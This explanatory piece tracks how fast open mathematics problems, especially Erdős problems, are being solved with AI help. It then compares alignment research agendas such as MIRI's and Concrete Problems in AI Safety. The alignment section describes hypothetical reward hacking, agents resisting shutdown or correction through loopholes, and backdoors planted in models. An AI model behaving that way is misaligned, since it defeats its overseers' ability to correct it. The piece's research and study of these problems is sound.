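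In a 2019 comment on Lipton's post, Ivan Gusev suggested that each new tool sharply raises the chance of a solution, but that the chance then falls. That would happen if a tool quickly solved the problems it suited and left the rest. The hazard rate could instead stay high because the tools keep improving. It will take a long time to tell from the famous lists which is right. At the old rate of 0.68% a year, Smale's 13 remaining problems would yield about 0.4 solutions in the next five years. At twice that rate they would yield 0.9, a difference too small to detect, while at ten times the rate they would yield nearly four. Detecting a smaller change takes a collection with hundreds of open questions, such as Paul Erdős's problems, on which the pace has picked up since 2025.

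## Larger problem collections and the effect of AI systems since 2025

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters and often offered prize money for solutions. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website because he found it hard to keep track of which were solved, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. The website started with a couple of hundred problems and had 1,221 by October 2026, of which 645 were unresolved.

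At Hisano and Sornette's rate of 1% a year, 645 open problems should yield six or seven solutions a year, so a change of pace would show within months. But Bloom did not design the site to track how fast problems are solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that the company's model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. The solutions were in published papers that Bloom had missed. Bloom replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

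### What Bloom's database records

Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* tracks the database over time. On 17 October 2026 the database listed 576 problems as resolved (47.2%). Of these, 336 had a proof, 139 a disproof and 101 some other kind of solution. The unresolved problems include three whose statements are independent of the usual axioms of set theory. Counting these three as resolved, as the precedent of Hilbert's problems suggests, would raise the rate only to 47.4%. Another 11 problems have ambiguous statements.

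The database also records which solutions exist in Lean. It listed 318 in October. Five of these were for problems still marked unresolved, because a Lean solution can appear before a person has reviewed it. In September 2025, only about three of the 352 resolved problems had a Lean solution.

The completion rate rose from 35.5% in September 2025 by almost 12 percentage points in 13 months, but the number of unresolved problems also rose, from 640 to 645. Contributors added 229 problems in that time, and the 175 that were open nearly offset the 177 that changed to resolved. Without the additions, the rate could have reached about 53%.

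The table shows how often existing entries changed to resolved. The figure in the first row comes from Quanta Magazine, and the others from Willems.

| Period | Problems marked resolved | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 to August 2025 | 111 | 5.6 |
| September 2025 to February 2026 | 94 | 16 |
| March to May 2026 | 49 | 16 |
| June to September 2026 | 34 | 8.5 |

October 2025 and January 2026 had the most changes, with 28 each, while November 2025 and June 2026 had three each. Willems warns that these are the dates of database updates, which can come long after the mathematics was done.

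Since September 2025, the open problems in the Erdős database have changed status at a rate of about 25% a year. The earlier rate was at least 10% a year, ten times the rate that Hisano and Sornette fitted to famous conjectures. But mathematicians were solving fewer than a tenth of Erdős's problems each year, because many of the entries that changed status already had an answer in print. Others had attracted so little effort that listing them publicly was enough to get them solved. The database therefore gives the rate of status changes, but it doesn't show how many of those changes were new mathematics.

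### Old answers, new proofs and flawed questions

AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems to solved status between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Scientific American. In this first surge, they helped mostly by improving literature searches, which turned up existing solutions. Willems's table shows 88 changes in those five months, plus 24 problems that entered the database already solved, so AI had a part in nearly all the changes.

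An old solution could easily be mistaken for a new one. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, posted what he believed was the first solution by a language model to an Erdős problem that no human had solved. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem, number 333, in a 1977 paper.

Ten days later the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, and this time nobody found an earlier solution. The same month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported using the company's Gemini model to go through 700 conjectures marked open, and finding four new solutions and nine forgotten ones.

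AI systems then produced new proofs for better-known problems. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be one unit apart. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation".

A proof can fail to resolve the intended problem if the problem is worded imprecisely. DeepMind announced in May that an AI agent had resolved nine of 353 Erdős problems written in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, found that the nine statements came from seven problems, because contributors had split some problems into parts and added variants. Only four of the seven were unambiguously resolved.

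For example, problem 741 uses the word "density", meaning the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. Density can be defined in several ways because that share may not approach a fixed value as one counts higher. The agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, while a third version is still open. The database marks the problem as solved. It has no separate status for answers that depend on a doubtful reading of the problem, so the number of such answers is unknown.

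### A test that counts the failures

In his lecture at the 2026 congress, Terence Tao complained about the evidence on AI and open problems: "Successes are announced and failures are not." If a company announces 30 solutions, it may have tried 40 problems or 4,000. Companies also rarely disclose how much computing they used or how much their mathematicians helped.

Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős with Tom Adamczewski of the research institute Epoch AI to avoid these problems. In August 2026 Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems then open on his site. He picked those he thought hardest and most interesting, and included only those for which a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each conjecture is stated in Lean, and a model must prove either the statement or its negation. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working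 time. It has an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers but no internet access.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

This is better evidence of what AI systems can do than a series of announced solutions, because the researchers fixed the list before anyone knew the outcome and reported every attempt. Because they reported Astra's 66 failures along with its two successes, we can calculate a success rate of about 3%. At $300 an attempt, a solution costs about $10,000.

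Two successes out of 68 are compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4% to 10%, and zero out of 68 with a rate of up to about 5%, so the single run can't show that Astra is better than the other four models. Repeated attempts show that its successes were not luck, though, since it solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four.

With larger budgets, Astra solved three more problems at least once. One was problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931. The problem is to find how small the largest of n whole numbers can be if every selection of them has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fraction, some sets have a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

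Another 56 of the conjectures remained unsolved after a total of 172 attempts. If the average chance of success had been 5% per attempt, the probability of 172 failures would have been about 1 in 7,000, so the true average was probably below 2%. Astra could solve a few of the conjectures almost every time but had little chance with most of the others.

The test probably understates what the models can do, because they have to write their proofs in Lean. The unit distance disproof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but its later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The 18 pages could cite a deep theorem that the Lean version had to prove from scratch. A model may find a correct argument but use up its budget before formalising it.

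Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before August. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had solutions, many of them from a single release by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, organised into 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure that used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

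About 42% of the main results in the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had a Lean proof, the blogger Zvi writes in *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI also corrected proofs, hypotheses and citations in 14 others, which Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* lists.

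These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. The true share with errors is probably higher, since specialists need months to read so much. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he expects some serious errors in the proofs not checked in Lean.

Readers disagreed about the quality of the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the papers "AI slop" and told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than before. After OpenAI published ten results by Astra in August, experts found that two of the most exciting ones used recent ideas without proper citation, according to Scientific American, although the company had said there had been no progress on the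 main results for at least a decade.

It is harder to establish how many of the 372 groups answer questions that somebody had already listed. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted described "hundreds" of open questions but did not endorse the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Several mathematicians suspected that the model itself had posed some of the questions, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed. An answer to such a question may be good mathematics, but it cannot raise the completion rate of any existing list.

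The best available count is from Zvi, who reports that the release covers 90 of the 500 most important open problems in the ranking by ProofAtlas, an online catalogue of mathematics. That would be 18% of the list in one day. By OpenAI's own count, the release includes solutions to 372 of the 4,000 problems attempted, or about 9%. The model may have solved more, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. Nobody outside the company can check, because it has not published the list of problems the model failed to solve. Sutherland has asked for that list.

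### ProofAtlas's top 500

The edition of ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) dated 6 October gives the following statuses:

| Status | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 238 | 48% |
| Open, with subcases solved | 243 | 49% |
| Open, with a disputed claim | 11 | 2% |
| Claimed solution under review | 6 | 1% |
| On hold because of doubts about the entry | 2 | 0.4% |

To make this ranking, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and two Chinese companies compared problems in pairs, and a statistical model combined the results into a score for each of 1,273 candidates. ProofAtlas warns that the ranking is not an expert consensus. If the models share a bias toward certain fields, the ranking will have the same bias. The problems' statuses are also unevenly documented, since only 148 of the 500 entries have a dated status note.

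The list has no completion rate comparable to the one for Hilbert's problems, because later editions drop solved problems. It is mainly useful here for showing how common partial results are. If each problem with solved subcases earned half credit, the list would score 24% even with no complete solutions. The edition has the same date as OpenAI's release, yet only six entries have a claim under review, far fewer than the 90 that Zvi reports. ProofAtlas had either already removed the solved problems or not yet recorded the new claims.

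### Did the rate rise for every kind of problem?

The strongest evidence that the hazard rate has changed comes from Bloom's 68 conjectures, because he chose them in advance for their difficulty. At 1% a year, the expected number of solutions between August and the end of October was about 0.15. There were 17, roughly a hundred times as many. Literature searches that turned up existing solutions can't explain this, because Bloom knew these problems well and most had received decades of attention.

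The trials with a known number of attempts also show an increase.

| Trial | Problems tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 conjectures marked open | 4, plus 9 found in old papers | 0.6% |
| DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 Lean statements | 9 | 2.5% |
| Epoch AI, August 2026 | 68 hard conjectures | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 problems | 372 groups of results | About 9% |

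The first three rows understate the progress, because the 68 conjectures were harder than the average Erdős problem. The last row is the least comparable, since OpenAI chose the problems and judged the results.

The increase has been uneven. Status changes on Bloom's site slowed to about half their spring pace between June and September 2026, before OpenAI's new model solved many of the hardest problems at once. This fits Ivan Gusev's suggestion that each new tool quickly solves the problems it suits and then runs out of them. The next tool can also arrive soon, as at least 12 of the 63 conjectures that Astra had failed to solve had solutions within two months.

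Most of the gains are in a few fields. Erdős worked mainly in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which Quanta Magazine reports have been easier for language models than other areas. OpenAI's release covers a much wider range of fields, including algebra, geometry and mathematical physics, so this difference may be shrinking. But nobody can compare success rates between fields without a list of the problems the models failed to solve.

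Difficulty matters too, though less than it did a year ago. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts in which only 1–2% succeeded, mostly on easier problems. Bloom writes that many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. He makes an exception for three famous ones, including the unit distance conjecture. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* notes that the October release contained no solution to any Millennium problem that was still open. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed six weeks later.

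Every trial in the table used questions that somebody had already stated precisely. FrontierMath Erdős requires a statement in Lean, and where an Erdős problem was not well-posed, Bloom had to choose the version that best captured its spirit before a model could try it. There is no comparable evidence about problems like Hilbert's sixth or Smale's eighth, where part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. Adamczewski and Bloom also note that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who writes that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is "often much more difficult than proving them".

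Meanwhile, the human share of the hazard rate may be falling. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying, because "once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore". If others do the same, people will solve fewer problems without AI, and a future rise in the total number solved will hide that decline.

### What open problems are for

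Bloom hoped that his site would help mathematicians clear away the obscure problems and leave a core of difficult ones "to demonstrate the limits of our knowledge". If machines did the clearing, the core would still be useful, but it would also demonstrate the limits of machines.

In *Open problems, open mathematics*, a guest post on Tao's blog, the Northwestern University mathematician Antonio Auffinger (2026) observes that mathematicians freely share problems and even whole outlines of proofs with people they have just met. He suspects that this was safe because turning an outline into a proof took so much work. He worries that this openness will end if machines can do that work quickly and the rules for giving credit stay the same. Some colleagues have told him that they will no longer post their papers online before publication. He has seen trainees rush out papers for fear that others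 would carry out strategies the trainees had already described, and he now advises his own students to be careful about sharing unfinished work.

If he is right, the hazard rate will become harder to measure. Lists like Bloom's depend on people publishing questions they can't answer. If mathematicians withhold the problems they think a machine could solve, the public lists will fill up with problems that machines have already failed to solve, and the rate will seem to fall.

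Auffinger does not oppose using AI in mathematics. He thinks the purpose of mathematics is still "to ask questions and to understand", and that open problems serve this purpose by showing other people where to look. Biologists faced a similar conflict over genetic data. During the Human Genome Project they agreed to release DNA sequences quickly, and a later agreement tried to ensure that the people who produced the data got proper credit. Auffinger doesn't know what the equivalent in mathematics would be, but he wants mathematicians to change how they give credit so that sharing a problem remains a reasonable choice.

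## How lists of alignment problems are written

The trials of AI systems on open mathematical problems all used questions that somebody had already stated precisely. Most published alignment problems are not stated that precisely. The people who pose them often don't say what would count as a solution, and several explain why.

### From theory to experiments

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, published its list in December 2014 as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). The paper is about how to design a machine that is smarter than people and still reliably pursues beneficial goals. It lists 14 "technical problems" and one "philosophical problem", on what people should do when they are unsure what they ought to do.

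Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that researchers could make progress on immediately, that few people were already working on, whose solutions would help with aligned systems in particular, and that could not safely be handed over to AI systems. They left out program verification, the methods for proving that software does what its designers specified, because many people already studied it. They still considered it crucial, so the list does not rank problems by importance.

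One of the problems, called domesticity, is: "How can an intelligent agent be safely incentivized to have a low impact?" An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. "Low impact" is hard to define. An agent forbidden to affect the physical world could not compute, because its memory is physical. Forbidding only big changes doesn't work either, because the agent's behaviour influences its programmers, who influence the rest of the world.

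Another problem, utility indifference, is closer to mathematics. Suppose an agent has a shutdown button and maximises a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. If the agent expects 10 units from continuing its task and 3 from shutting down, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 12, it has a reason to press the button itself. In the first case, adding 7 units to the value of shutting down would make the two outcomes equal. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether some utility function makes an agent switch its preferences on demand without any incentive to cause or prevent the switch. They describe a technique by Stuart Armstrong as a partial solution.

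The "Löbian obstacle" comes from Gödel's second theorem, which was also an obstacle to solving Hilbert's second problem. An agent that builds a smarter successor would like to reason that the successor uses the same logic, that this logic is sound, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound. But the theorem prevents the agent from proving even that its logic is consistent, and simply assuming that the logic is sound leads to contradictions. The problem is to find a way for agents to trust similar agents without this paradox.

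In July 2016 MIRI announced a second agenda, on systems that learn from data, and planned to divide its time about equally between the two (MIRI, *New paper: "Alignment for advanced machine learning systems"*, 2016). The new agenda covers eight research areas. Taylor and colleagues (2016) describe two approaches that recur across them: giving a system the right objective, and keeping it from doing great damage when the objective is slightly wrong.

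A month earlier, six researchers from Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list for people who build machine learning systems. They wanted problems that were "ready for experimentation today", and thought discussing superintelligent machines could lead to needless speculation that lacks precision.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates its five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The robot should not knock over a vase to finish faster (side effects). It should do the right thing even if people can only rarely check its work (scalable oversight). While learning, it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration). It should not assume that what works in an office also works in a factory (distributional shift). It should not game its reward function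 (reward hacking). For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision.

The problem of side effects is nearly the same as domesticity, but Amodei and colleagues go further by working through possible solutions. One is to penalise the robot for any difference between the room and its starting state. The robot would then also resist changes that other people make. Another is to compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident. The result also depends on how one measures difference, because a spinning fan can count as unchanging or as constantly changing.

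"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests an experiment in which an agent has to move a block through a simple simulated world full of vases, which are in different places each time. The experiment tests whether the agent learns to avoid the vases without being explicitly told to. The eventual goal is a method that also works in "totally new applications". The paper doesn't specify how many vases the agent may break, or how many new applications the method must work in, to count as success.

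Two of their other experiments come closer to a test. In one, an agent that sees its reward in only a random 10% of attempts must learn to balance a pole "nearly as quickly" as if it always saw the reward. In the other, a speech recogniser trained on a standard dataset must accurately estimate its own reliability on noisy and accented speech, without getting worse on the original data. An outsider could run both tests, but would first have to decide what "nearly" means and how accurate the estimates must be.

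*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, 2021) is a successor to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Schulman and Steinhardt also co-wrote. They present it as a roadmap for the field, with four problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Systemic safety means using machine learning to reduce dangers in the setting where AI systems operate, such as cyberattacks. They summarise the alignment problem as "Build models that represent and safely optimize hard-to-specify human values."

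The four problems contain 14 topics, each with a motivation and a set of research directions for the next few years. Side effects reappear under "unintended consequences", with the suggestion that agents should prefer actions that are easy to reverse. A few topics come with a way to measure success, such as calibration, but none has a pass mark. When a perfectly calibrated weather model gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time.

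### Lists about language models

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained neural network carries out by studying the numbers inside it. Neel Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022) is mainly for newcomers to the field who want to know where to start. It divides the problems into nine categories and grades them from A to D. An A problem should take a beginner a few days to two weeks after some preparation. A D problem is "exciting and ambitious, but only a rough idea", and planning the project is part of the work.

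One of Nanda's examples is "Can you reverse engineer a one layer transformer doing 5 digit addition?" A transformer is the kind of network behind today's language models, and a single-layer one is small enough to study in detail. Nanda also asks whether the transformer's method resembles one that researchers had already found in a network that does modular addition. That network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles, much like adding hours on a clock face.

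Nanda does not define what a solution would be. For another problem, he tells readers to look for neurons that represent complex concepts, using a website that shows which texts activate each neuron most, and to keep testing an idea about a neuron "until you're confident in this hypothesis", so the researcher decides when the problem is solved. Some tasks are even less specific. In "Choose your own adventure", from *Toy language models*, an online copy of part of the list, the reader looks for text that a small model predicts very well and works out how the model does so.

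In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar and colleagues (2024) pose more than 200 questions, about the same number as in Nanda's title, but on a much wider subject. The questions are based on 18 challenges in three groups: the scientific understanding of language models, the methods for developing and deploying them, and the ways the technology and society affect each other (sociotechnical challenges).

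*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) covers the field as a whole. Its 29 authors, including Nanda, come from companies, non-profit groups and universities. They call it a "forward-facing review" of problems that researchers might benefit from prioritising, and they include problems that "require solutions before many scientific and practical benefits can be realized". That description explains why the problems matter, but a judge couldn't use it to decide when one of them is solved.

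*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) states its second problem as an outcome to be reached by 2050, in which people have solved AI's "continually evolving" challenges of safety, security and robustness. The deadline doesn't settle what would count as a solution, because there is no fixed set of challenges to check in 2050.

### Four kinds of problem

The table sorts the items on two lists, MIRI's theoretical list from 2014 and an experimental list from 2021, by what each item calls for. The classification was made for this reference. An item on the MIRI list is a problem that Soares and Fallenstein label as one. An item on the 2021 list is a topic for which Hendrycks and colleagues give a separate motivation and research directions. An item that calls for several things is sorted by the main one.

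| Kind | What the item asks for | Soares and Fallenstein | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement to prove or refute | A yes-or-no answer, in terms clear enough for an argument to settle it | 1 of 15 (7%) | 0 of 14 |
| A thing to build that meets a test | A method or system, with a result that an outsider could check | 4 of 15 (27%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| A phenomenon to explain | How or why something already observed happens | 0 of 15 | 0 of 14 |
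| A field to develop | A theory or an improvement, with no such result | 10 of 15 (67%) | 11 of 14 (79%) |

The only statement to prove or refute is utility indifference. Either a suitable utility function exists, or somebody could prove that it doesn't.

MIRI includes a way around the Löbian obstacle among its four things to build because logicians can check whether a proposed system of reasoning avoids the paradox. Another is a way to reason about logical facts that one hasn't had time to work out. A person may know exactly how a complicated machine works and still not know where it will drop a ball, because following every step takes too long. Ordinary probability theory doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that people know everything that follows from their beliefs. Soares and Fallenstein ask for a method by which a reasoner with limited time can approximate consistent probabilities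 for logical statements.

The other two problems concern how a machine learns what people want. If every training example of something good shows happy people, a machine can't tell from the examples whether lifelike puppets imitating happiness would be just as good. Soares and Fallenstein want a method that detects such gaps, and one could test it by leaving a gap on purpose. They also want a model of the human operator that can become arbitrarily accurate and from which a machine can extract the operator's preferences. This problem is the most doubtful of the four, because nobody has an independent record of a person's preferences to compare with the result.

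The 2021 list contains three things to build: calibrated models, detectors for unusual inputs, and detectors for backdoors. The detectors for unusual inputs should catch most such inputs and rarely raise false alarms. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that an attacker plants in a model. For example, a face-recognition system with a backdoor might open the door to anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery. Researchers can plant backdoors themselves and see whether a detector finds them.

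Another reader could reasonably sort some items differently. Three more topics on the 2021 list include a partial test: finding hidden capabilities, defending against cyberattacks, and helping leaders make decisions. Three of the fields to develop on MIRI's list name at least one condition that a solution must meet. Moving all six would reduce the number of fields to develop from 21 of 29 to 15, or about half, with 7 of MIRI's 15 items and 8 of the other 14 remaining. Counting the model of the operator as a field to develop, and changing nothing else, would raise the number from 21 to 22.

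The size of the items also affects the count, as it did when people split Hilbert's eighth problem. All five problems that Amodei and colleagues list would be classed as fields to develop, but most of the experiments they suggest would be things to build.

Neither list in the table includes problems that require explaining a phenomenon, but Nanda often poses them. Five of the eight example problems in his introduction are of this kind. For instance, he asks why a small model learns five-digit addition one digit at a time, with a sudden improvement for each digit. The other three examples are yes-or-no questions that an observation could settle, such as whether a certain kind of backup component exists. He chose the eight examples to introduce his categories, so the full list may have a different mix.

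### The Hilbert problems they resemble

The alignment problems that name a field to develop are most like the five Hilbert problems with no criterion for when they are solved. The best known of those five is problem 23, which calls for "further development" of the methods of the calculus of variations. Similarly, value learning in the 2021 list aims "to develop better approximations of our values". Neither wording specifies when the work would be finished. But the calculus of variations already had accepted theorems and methods in 1900, so mathematicians could agree on what counted as an advance. Hendrycks and colleagues note that values such as happiness and good judgment are hard to define and measure.

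Hilbert's sixth problem, on axioms for physics, resembles what MIRI calls naturalized induction. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that sees one bit of data at a time, considers every environment a computer could simulate, and gives more weight to simpler ones. His predictor is not part of the world it predicts, as a real machine would be. Soares and Fallenstein ask for a similar description of a predictor inside its own environment. Hilbert likewise wanted to extend to physics the axiomatic treatment that had worked in geometry. In both cases, working out exactly what to ask is a large part of the task.

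MIRI also asks, "Can logical counterfactuals be formalized in a satisfactory way?" A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if a computer program gave an output it doesn't give. The answer depends on what "satisfactory" means, even though the question is phrased as yes-or-no. Hilbert's problem 20 has the same weakness, because it leaves open what counts as a solution.

Utility indifference is more like problem 10. Either problem could be answered by finding an object with the stated properties or by proving that no such object exists.

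### Why authors leave problems open

The concepts needed to state alignment problems precisely may not exist yet. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, while a chess position allows many moves. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that explores the tree of all possible moves and replies and works backwards from the results. The full tree is far too large to build, but Shannon's description shows programmers what their shortcuts approximate. MIRI hoped to supply a similar account of intelligence in general.

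The agenda's problem of reasoning about unproved logical statements shows how research can change the question. Such reasoning needs initial probabilities. Marcus Hutter and his colleagues defined a set of these with desirable properties, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski then proved that no computer can approximate it. Soares and Fallenstein write that it isn't yet clear which properties are desirable or even possible. If they had made Hutter's properties the closure criterion, they would have asked for something impossible. Proving it impossible could still have been a useful answer, as it was for Hilbert's tenth problem, but it would not have given an agent a way to reason. This supports Jeremy Gray's defence of Hilbert's vagueness, at least for problems of this kind.

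AI systems also change quickly, so a question about them may depend on which systems exist, whereas the Riemann hypothesis means the same today as it did in 1859. Hendrycks and colleagues revised the 2016 list "with the benefit of five years of hindsight" and added problems such as abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow. In July 2024, about two years after publishing his list, Nanda added a note that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems. The list doesn't mention sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a network's activity down into simpler features, which he had come to consider one of the more interesting areas of research.

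A reader in the discussion *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed. He thought the two must develop together, so an agenda that ignores progress in building AI may need revision. Soares and Fallenstein accept that their work might turn out to be irrelevant, but they consider making no preparations a larger risk. MIRI also defends theory as a sensible choice when nobody knows how future systems will work. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a page that introduces the agenda, describes basic concepts as the results most likely to stay useful in that situation.

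This argument is strongest for questions that don't mention any particular kind of system, such as the Löbian obstacle. Rapid change also doesn't require vague wording, because an author could set a precise test for the models of a given year and replace it later.

A third reason is that many authors want to bring people into the field, and a problem can do that even if nobody ever agrees that it is solved. Soares and Fallenstein end with a "call to arms", and MIRI hoped that its open problems would guide researchers who wanted to start early. Nanda tells beginners that a failed project is still "a big win" if they gain skills from it. Jay Bailey, a reader of Nanda's series, put its problems into a spreadsheet so that people could sort them by difficulty, find collaborators and avoid duplicating work (*Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability*).

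### The case for sharper questions

In *In your preferred area of AI alignment, what is the simplest concrete unsolved problem?*, forum user agg set a stricter standard for problems. A problem is concrete if a neutral third party, given the problem and a proposed solution, could consistently tell whether it is solved. It is simplest if weakening any of its conditions gives a problem that somebody has already solved. Agg's example of a solved simpler version is the weak Goldbach conjecture, that every odd number above five is the sum of three primes.

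One commenter recommended Nanda's list but then doubted that its task of hunting for "interesting neurons" would pass agg's test, and suspected that Nanda meant something different by "concrete". Nanda calls a problem concrete if a newcomer can easily start on it, while agg requires that a stranger be able to tell when the work is finished. A newcomer can easily start hunting for interesting neurons, but a stranger couldn't tell when the hunt was finished, and the reverse is true of proving Goldbach's conjecture.

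Hilbert's list gives some support to agg's standard, since the problems with a clear criterion for what counts as a solution have been solved at by far the highest rate. Alignment problems without checkable answers also can't be used in trials like those of AI systems on the Erdős problems.

The main danger of a precise question is that it can differ from the one people care about. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example from research on deliberately misleading inputs. Much of that work assumes an attacker can make only small changes to an image, as measured by a certain formula. This problem is well defined, and studying it has helped the field. But somebody trying to get a copied picture past a copyright filter can rotate it, which is a large change by the formula even though a person would consider it trivial. Hendrycks and colleagues advise researchers not to focus too heavily on any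 one simplified problem.

The danger is greater if a machine tries to satisfy the definition. Soares and Fallenstein expect that an agent penalised for "manipulation", even under an exact definition, would find ways to resist correction that fall just outside that definition. Mathematical objects can't exploit loopholes in a question, although solvers have found loopholes in some of the Erdős problems.

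A clear test therefore works best where passing it is the same as having the desired property, as with calibration on a given set of forecasts. For domesticity, most of the problem is finding the right definition of "low impact", so a test chosen too early could measure the wrong property. Amodei and colleagues partly avoid this difficulty by stating a broad problem and suggesting small experiments. Success in an experiment is then evidence about the problem and need not be treated as the solution. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited (2024)* compares three of their five definitions with real cases to find aspects of those cases that existing frameworks leave out.

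Hendrycks and colleagues suggest another approach for backdoors, a continuing competition in which some researchers plant flaws and others try to find them. Each round has a clear winner, and the attackers can adapt to what the detectors have learned. But no round is final, so a detector that finds every flaw this year may miss some the next. They recommend that safety methods in general be tested over time as well as by experts. Their example is Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. The proof passed peer review and stood for years before somebody found the flaw.

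## How progress on alignment lists is judged, and whether mathematical rates carry over

Alignment research has no equivalent of the Clay institute, which decides when any of its seven problems has been solved. Researchers have judged progress with theorems, a prize contest, measurements of how AI models behave and surveys of published work.

### A theorem about logical uncertainty

One problem on MIRI's 2014 agenda asks how a reasoner with limited time should assign probabilities to logical statements that it hasn't yet proved or refuted. MIRI's announcement of the agenda, *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), listed a supporting paper of "questions" on the subject. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues gave an answer in *Logical Induction* (September 2016).

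Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then in standard logic every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2 before calculating any digits of π.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market that runs while a slow program proves theorems one after another. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a 40% probability is a price of 40 cents. If a share in φ costs 40 cents and a share in "not φ" costs 35 cents, a trader can buy both for 75 cents and be sure of receiving $1, without knowing anything about φ. A reasoner meets the "logical induction criterion" if no trading strategy that a computer can generate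 in polynomial time can make unlimited profits at limited risk.

Many desirable properties follow from this one condition. Suppose φ has a proof but its price stays below 90 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day gains at least 10 cents on each, and the total grows without limit, so the criterion rules out such prices. The price of a statement that no proof refutes also can't sink to zero. If it did, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25, another at 12.5 and so on, spending no more than $1 in total on an unlimited number of shares that could still pay out.

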